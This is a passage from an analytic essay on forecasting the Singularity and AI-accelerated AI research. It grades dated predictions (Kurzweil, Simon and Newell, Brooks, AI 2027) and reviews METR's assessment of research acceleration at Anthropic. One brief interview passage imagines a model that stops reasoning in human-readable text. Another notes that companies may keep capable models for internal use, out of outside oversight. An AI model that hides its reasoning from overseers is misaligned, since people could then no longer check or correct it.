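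A company with an automated coder, one of the lower rungs, may still badly want its engineers, because the definition compares AI without people to people without AI. Cotra separates three stages. At "adequacy", machines can just about make progress without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed progress up. A laboratory that would lose 80 per cent of its pace without AI and 70 per cent without people has passed parity but still needs its people. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive.

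The ladder tracks AI that does AI research, which is the mechanism of Good's intelligence explosion, but its rungs are hard to observe. No company is likely to fire its whole staff to test whether AI can do the research alone, and Cotra thinks adequacy could pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to machines that could barely do it. Forecasters therefore need substitutes, such as the time horizon. But the AI Futures Project says it doesn't know which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one assumption about how the time horizon grows could move the project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

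The project now prefers to track how much AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version of this method, Kokotajlo sets the automated coder milestone at a speedup of about 20 times. This measure is closer to what the definition describes, but much of the evidence comes from surveys of AI companies' employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

The project has also loosened its definition of a superhuman AI researcher. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, such an AI had to do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In practice, it had to match what the company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Since December 2025, as the project disclosed in a footnote, it has only had to match those researchers as they are. An AI that met the new definition in 2027 would not necessarily have met the one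 in the original scenario. Cotra thinks that changing the definition can easily double or triple a forecast of a few years.

Even the top of the ladder is not quite the Singularity. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains an ability, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. People might recognise the last of these only afterwards. It is easier to test whether events are becoming impossible to foresee. If they are, good forecasters' one-year predictions should get steadily worse, even on subjects other than AI.

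### What would change researchers' minds

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put the question to AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

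The interviews are useful mainly as a collection of tests that informed people proposed, and 22 of the interviews included at least one. They can't show how common any opinion is, because the researchers did not choose people at random and most of those they invited did not take part. One researcher, working alone, also sorted the answers into themes.

Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor in China suggested as a milestone an AI writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI. A researcher at a frontier company chose a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, as the researcher assumed, AI would reach that milestone in spring 2027.

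Other participants wanted to see an AI do research. One would be impressed if an AI trained a language model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely by itself, even if it couldn't do so reliably. The same person suggested looking for a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity. A PhD student wanted an AI to invent a new way of refining models after their main training and show that it worked on a large model.

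A researcher at a frontier company gave a three-stage answer that comes closest to Vinge's idea of a horizon. In the first stage, nobody understands how a model works. In the second, the model stops reasoning in text people can read. In the third, it achieves things that people could not understand however it explained them, just as a 10-year-old could not follow an explanation of today's language models.

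The abilities that are easiest to measure may not matter most. Fifteen participants separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One participant said they would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. That ability is more relevant than writing 10,000 lines of code, but it is much harder to score because even experts often can't tell which ideas are good. A forecasting researcher saw the same problem in "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers. The researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

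The criteria for a good milestone conflict, and no single event meets them all. A reasonable compromise is to combine a precise test, such as whether an AI system can train a model without human help, with a broader measure of whether research as a whole is getting faster.

Secrecy could keep outsiders from verifying either kind of milestone. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, though the figure in the study's abstract is 17 of 25. If companies did this, outsiders would depend on evaluators with inside access.

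Participants at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. But only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. So most of the doubters disagreed about the obstacles, and milestones can show whether those obstacles are being overcome.

### Steps and goals for the human body

The PhD student also warned that milestones in biology would come more slowly, because showing that a new drug is effective may take months or years of laboratory work. That makes it especially important to distinguish a step towards a transhumanist goal from the goal itself.

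| Hope | What people would observe | Step or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | A treatment that begins in middle age makes ordinary mice live much longer, and several laboratories repeat the result | Step: many treatments that work in mice fail in people |
| Longer life | In a large randomised trial, one treatment delays several unrelated diseases of old age | Step: strong evidence that the treatment slows ageing itself |
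| Longer life | Year after year, people's remaining life expectancy does not fall as they get older | Goal: longevity escape velocity |
| Enhancement | An implant lets a paralysed patient communicate as fast as other people talk | Step: it restores a normal ability |
| Enhancement | Robots the size of blood cells work safely in a living person's brain | Step: Kurzweil's proposed route to extending thought |
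| Enhancement | Healthy people with an implant, drug or genetic change far outperform the best people without one, and the advantage lasts | Goal |
| Brain emulation | Researchers map every connection in a mouse's brain | Step: a map alone does not reproduce behaviour |
| Brain emulation | A model that researchers build from a scan of one animal's brain shows what that particular animal had learned | Step: strong evidence that scans can capture memories |
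| Brain emulation | A model that researchers build from a scan of one person's brain remembers and decides as that person would | Goal, whether or not the model is conscious |

Some steps are much stronger evidence than others. An implant for paralysed patients is on the path to enhancement, but ordinary medicine would probably produce one even if nobody ever enhanced a healthy brain, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A model that displayed one mouse's memories would be far stronger evidence, because it is hard to see how researchers could build one without solving much of the problem.

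Kurzweil has predicted longevity escape velocity by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying in 2024 that by then people who are "diligent" will get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passes.

The prediction has a clear date but a vague condition. If national statistics show nothing unusual in 2030, he can say that most people weren't diligent enough. To make the prediction testable, he would have to say beforehand which people count and how to measure their life expectancy.

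A group of 70-year-olds with an average of 15 years left would normally have a little over 14 left at 71, but at escape velocity they would still have at least 15. A gain in a single year would not prove that escape velocity had been reached. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by 1.1 years in 2022, mainly because fewer people were dying of Covid. Kurzweil's bolder claims cannot be tested soon. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in his 2024 audience would live for five hundred years, a prediction nobody can check until the 2400s at the earliest.

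A test of brain emulation is open to the same kind of shortcut that spoiled the Turing test. A language model that had read all of someone's letters and emails might fool their friends without copying anything from their brain. A fair test would have to keep such records from the people building the emulation and include questions about things that only the original person knew.

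## How dated predictions have fared

A famous prediction put a singularity in world population on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7 per cent, and it rose to infinity on that date. The actual population that day was a little more than eight billion.

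The forecast depended on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, and the paper advocated smaller families to prevent that. The margin of error, five and a half years either way, reflected only how closely the curve fitted past data and left out the chance that people would change their behavior.

Population growth slowed from the 1960s, soon after the forecast was made, as Alexander (2019) explains in *1960*. Yet Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, half-way to the predicted date. It had started slightly above the curve, so the curve needed decades to catch up. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, and the real rate was about half that. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast sound some 25 years after its mechanism had failed.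 Forecasts that extend a trend in AI could go wrong in the same way. A month before the predicted date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that runaway growth of this kind is back "as a hypothesis about software".

The deadlines in the best-known predictions about machine intelligence have not yet passed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and 2030 is four years away. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. AI Impacts quotes his 2005 prediction that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. The publisher's description of his 2024 book gives the same deadline for AI overtaking people and predicts superintelligent AI during the 2030s. Until those dates arrive, the best evidence about his judgement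 is his predictions for years that have already passed.

### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made hundreds of short predictions about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

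Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, wanted Kurzweil's predictions to be assessed independently. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second, separately recruited group of volunteers also rated them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. The software engineer Dan Luu rated Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, and was much stricter than the other assessors.

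| Who marked them | Which predictions | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| The second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| The 34 volunteers of 2020 | 105 for 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | The list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Part of the gap comes from how Kurzweil counts near misses. He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true in the next year or two. That is reasonable for a book that made its predictions by decade, but only 12 of the 147 predictions are in this category.

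Kurzweil also interpreted some of his predictions generously when he graded them. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing iPods that people wore on their sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller. He called this essentially correct, though his first example was a drone with a wingspan of 4.5 feet.

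The score also depends on how the marker splits a forecast into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a score of 50 per cent even though the more interesting half was wrong. Requiring every part to be right lowers the score. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only 34 per cent of the time. One reader who applied this stricter standard put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20 per cent.

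These percentages have no baseline, because nobody has worked out how many of the predictions would have come true by chance. Armstrong argues that even 30 per cent is much better than chance, which seems true of the bolder predictions. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers judged most accurate was a safer one, that the human underclass would still be an issue. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so predicting faster laptops, supercomputers and phones is closer to making one prediction than three.

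I would trust the volunteers' figures more than Kurzweil's.

The people who marked Kurzweil's predictions had no stake in the result, whereas his businesses rely on the credibility of his vision, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out. Their marking also had faults, because people who don't follow a technology may not know that it already exists.

The lower score for 2019 is unsurprising for a longer forecast. The five predictions that every volunteer marked false all concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional images, including phone calls with life-like projections and convincing artificial touch. Kurzweil's predictions that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely changed from false to true within a year, when the 2020 pandemic led people to use technology they had owned for years.

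Kurzweil's errors vary too much between fields for a single correction to work. Some readers suspect that he is right about what will happen but ten years early, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Volunteers could test both ideas by grading his predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039.

### Software, hardware and bodies

A reader commenting on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but that his software predictions were much more accurate. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps mostly became good a few years later than he expected. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

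His hardware forecasts were worse, although he had the most data on computing. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) looks at his claim that a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. An Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 performed about 11 trillion, roughly 1,800 times fewer. He also expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common by then, but manufacturers still use silicon.

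AI arrived anyway, because companies spent millions of dollars on thousands of chips instead of waiting for one cheap machine to match a brain. If Kurzweil is right about 2029, it will be partly for the wrong reason, so his success would only weakly support the price curve behind the forecast.

Kurzweil marked most of his health predictions for 2009 correct, but many were about computers in hospitals, such as digital records, remote consultations and software that reads scans. The most medical of them was that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll of cancer and heart disease. As evidence, he cited a fall in American deaths from heart disease from 259.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006. He credited much of this to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he counted as early bioengineering. His figures don't show that bioengineering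 caused the fall.

In the same essay, he described a gene therapy for pulmonary hypertension, a fatal lung disease, from a company whose board he sat on. He wrote in a single sentence that the therapy "has cured" the disease and that it was still in human trials.

For 2019 he predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred. In the United States it was about 79. His date for longevity escape velocity has also moved:

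- In 2001, according to Luu, he expected medicine to add more than a year of life expectancy every year "within ten years", so by 2011.
- Shortly before joining Google at the end of 2012, he told Big Think that this was about 15 years away, or about 2027.
- He later told StarTalk that people "in touch with the technology" would get there by 2029.
- In June 2026, Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reported him as saying that ageing could stop being a one-way street within about a decade, or by about 2036.

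Forecasts still put the goal about ten years away, as they did in 2001. Luu also found that the first of these forecasts started from an inflated figure. Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but the actual increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

### Dates within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, each had chosen a date close to their own seventieth birthday. Her observation grew into the Maes–Garreau law, also named after the journalist Joel Garreau, which holds that people tend to place hopeful predictions about technology at the latest date they could still live to see.

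Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law in 2012 on 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. If the law were true, the predicted dates would cluster just before the forecasters' likely deaths. Instead, they were widely scattered, many well before that point and many well after it.

This is good evidence against the suspicion, which Shermer shares, that AI forecasters choose dates to suit their own lifespans. It is weaker evidence about Maes's colleagues, who were predicting mind uploading, because people who hope to escape death that way have a much stronger reason to want it within their lifetimes. Kurzweil's dates show the same difference. He will be 97 in 2045, so he is unlikely to have chosen that year for his own convenience, but every date he has given for escape velocity falls within his likely lifetime. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the latest date he gave.

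### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which will go with interest to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out rules far stricter than those of the five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer must do two things:

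- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median ranking for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The rules also exclude people whose intelligence a machine or genetic engineering has enhanced, so a successful transhumanist could not take part.

Kurzweil's bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users this question, and in October 2025 their forecast gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil himself rejected the claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test that year, and he expected more dubious claims to follow.

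But Kurzweil has prepared an excuse for losing. In a film he made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argues that this would still make his vision "essentially correct", because critics like Kapor think he is off by centuries, if the test is ever passed. He has a point, because four years is a small error for a forecast made 27 years ahead. But he decides afterwards how late a prediction can be and still count as correct. It would be fairer to measure the delay and apply the same measure to everyone.

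### How AI 2027 scored

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company in 2027 and then becomes superintelligent that same year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They scored each numerical prediction by the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so 50 per cent means progress was half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

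Progress fell furthest short of the scenario on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its market valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' main model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

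If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would end at about the end of 2028. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier, after METR's November report on Anthropic.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but much more strictly. Their February figure grouped the predictions by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, and taking the median would have given 84, but they reported the lower, grouped figure because they thought it a better guide.

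Still, the score covers only the scenario's first few months, which required little more than extending existing trends. The population forecast was also on schedule in 1994, so accuracy to date doesn't show that later predictions will hold. No result from 2025 could test the scenario's startling claim that automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year.

Some early enthusiasts did far worse when measured by pace. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicting in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, so progress ran at about 26 per cent of the predicted pace. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and 61 years later they still can't. The archive lists only forecasts that have failed or are still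 open, so it can't show how often such forecasts come true.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks only 11 forecasts and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

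### Marking the sceptics

Sceptics' claims should be checked in the same way, but they rarely include dates, which makes errors harder to see. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analysed Dreyfus's criticism of AI alongside Kurzweil's predictions and the plans of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field.

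Shermer came close to making a dated prediction in 2012, when he put human-level AI "centuries away". If "centuries" means at least two hundred years, and such AI arrives in 2050, the median date in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, Shermer would have been wrong by a factor of more than five, compared with about four for Simon and Newell. Aaronson's 2008 guess of many centuries or millennia would have been wrong by an even larger factor.

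Brooks keeps the most careful record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some reaching to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his yearly reviews. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explains that he gave each event a date by which it would happen, a date before which it would not, or both. He marked events he did not expect before 2050 "not in my lifetime". He does not change the dates, and he colours a prediction green once it proves entirely accurate. The 2023 scorecard had 14 green predictions.

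This is an excellent way to keep a record, but Brooks can score well more easily than Kurzweil. If Brooks wrote that something would happen no earlier than 2019, he was right if it hadn't happened by the end of 2018. Most bold technologies don't arrive in any given year, so a forecaster who keeps saying "not yet" will usually be right, but may fail to predict the year when one does arrive.

Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 per cent, mostly because Caplan made very cautious predictions and bet against other people's rash ones. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six such exams by 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on that exam.

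Even people who took AI seriously underestimated it on tests with clear answers. In early 2022, Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won gold in 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

Sceptics seem to do better at predicting how fast people will adopt AI than what it will be able to do, though the sample is small. They correctly doubted that radiologists would disappear by 2021 and that AI agents would be ordinary colleagues in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about capability, that AI would not outperform trained forecasters, also still held in May 2026.

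### What a good record is worth in another field

Luu graded the predictions of several well-known futurists besides Kurzweil, and none did well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The futurists usually applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only slightly. The more accurate forecasters knew a particular field very well and learned from their mistakes. Luu chose those forecasters from memory, which may have favoured those who turned out to be right, but says the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting reached similar conclusions from very different data.

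If forecasters are accurate because they know a field, success in one field should count for little in another. But Kurzweil argues that medicine has become an information technology, so the law he applies to computers now applies to the body too. In 2010 he predicted that medical methods would be a million times more powerful for the same cost in 20 years. If he were right, his record on computers would be relevant to ageing. However, the predicted date for escape velocity has moved about a year later with each year that has passed, which is not what we would expect if progress towards it were exponential.

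Kurzweil has predicted both human-level AI and longevity escape velocity for 2029. His record is a reason to take the AI forecast seriously but heavily discount the longevity forecast.

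## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion can begin only if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The most direct evidence that this is happening comes from inside Anthropic, which let the evaluator METR study how fast its models were improving and why.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use, and the computing power used to train models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*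 (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of what they could do.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

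The result depends heavily on the method. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' scores could make a real acceleration look smaller than it is.

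Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone following only Anthropic's public releases could see steady progress with one sudden jump, at its model Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models, which METR dated from the day most employees could use them.

METR is most confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Progress has sped up without AI's help before. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The 80 per cent estimate is therefore the most important figure for an intelligence explosion, but also the hardest for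 outsiders to check.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other material. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

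In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have thought the company further from that threshold than its own staff did.

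METR's verdict still deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, because METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and Anthropic did not control their conclusions. But it is one estimate for one company, and nobody else can reproduce it.

### Ten times the work, or a third more?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

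1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, the algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from the computing power they use for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
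3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the researchers may need a speed-up of about 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is worth far more than ten times the staff, because people in a large team duplicate each other's work and have to wait for one another. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

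Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls, where they used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model sped up their own work. By October 2026, the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

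Controlled trials may understate how much AI helps. METR (2026) found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, and that later ones probably speed them up. But trials require developers to do some tasks without AI, and those who expect a lot of help from it increasingly avoid submitting the tasks where it would help most. METR therefore thinks its measured speed-up is probably too low. Since surveys may exaggerate AI's help, the range of plausible speed-ups is very wide.

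The amount of code is no better a guide. Anthropic said that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing that put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive in three months.

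In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind about much of what they implied. He tests the staff's numbers by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. That figure follows if research output rises with the square root of headcount, because a sevenfold speed-up would then be worth 49 times the staff. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to the trade. A company that did would be close to having a superhuman AI researcher, and METR did not find this.

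OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. On Tadepalli's assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This understates AI's total contribution because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but it is still relevant because it covers nearly the same period as METR's acceleration. It also concerns a different company, and Anthropic's models may help more than OpenAI's.

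Tadepalli's other explanation is faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown to twice its usual level, a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks some increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

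The objection is good, but it explains only part of the acceleration. The speed-up in research work that OpenAI's survey implies would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. Multiplying that by 1.24 gives roughly 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli himself expects that AI helped more than the survey implies. If 1.9 is right, either AI has helped Anthropic's researchers a great deal or the company has found unusually good ideas, and outsiders can't tell which because of the redactions.

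Google DeepMind's recovery is also some evidence against the view that help from AI now determines which company leads. Tadepalli had dismissed the company as a contender because he assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models. Google DeepMind's new Gemini models then caught up on many benchmarks, although its figures on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He concedes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models may still be ahead.

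### What AI can finish by itself

AI could make every researcher ten times as fast without being able to replace any of them, because it might still need a person to decide what to do next. The share of work that AI can finish alone is therefore separate evidence from how much it speeds researchers up.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models to decide who had led each part. OpenAI (2026) used a stricter test in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent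 in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR's own tests give much longer times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The original time horizon study projected that AI would reach 167 hours, a working month, in 2030. At the new rate, it would get there around September 2027.

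A model with a time horizon of 27 hours succeeds only half the time on tasks that take a person that long, though it usually works much faster than a person would. In an explanation for METR, a main author of the original study warned that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98 per cent before automating them is worthwhile. He added that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over, because a more capable AI also fails in more complicated ways, and each failure takes people longer to fix. The measurements are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

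Tasks that need judgement are a bigger problem for anyone who expects AI to take over research soon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. When models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to show. Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan expects AI to spread slowly, said these weaknesses did not surprise him.

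The evaluation task is especially relevant because designing evaluations is part of AI research. But a score of zero doesn't measure how far models are from succeeding, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case against the benchmarks from the companies' data. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark results suggest for the same models. The benchmark estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmarks imply 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

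Naam is right that performance on real work is far below performance on benchmarks, but the ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap because it uses an 80 per cent success standard, which is very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, no AI can meet that standard at any task length. At a 50 per cent standard, the ratio is nearer to ten, because OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours and METR's best result is 27 hours.

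Naam also finds that OpenAI's actual time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a more serious objection, since the forecasts depend on the rate of growth. But people give an AI harder work as they come to trust it, which would make its progress look slower than it is. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents also doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

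### How the forecasts moved to 2027

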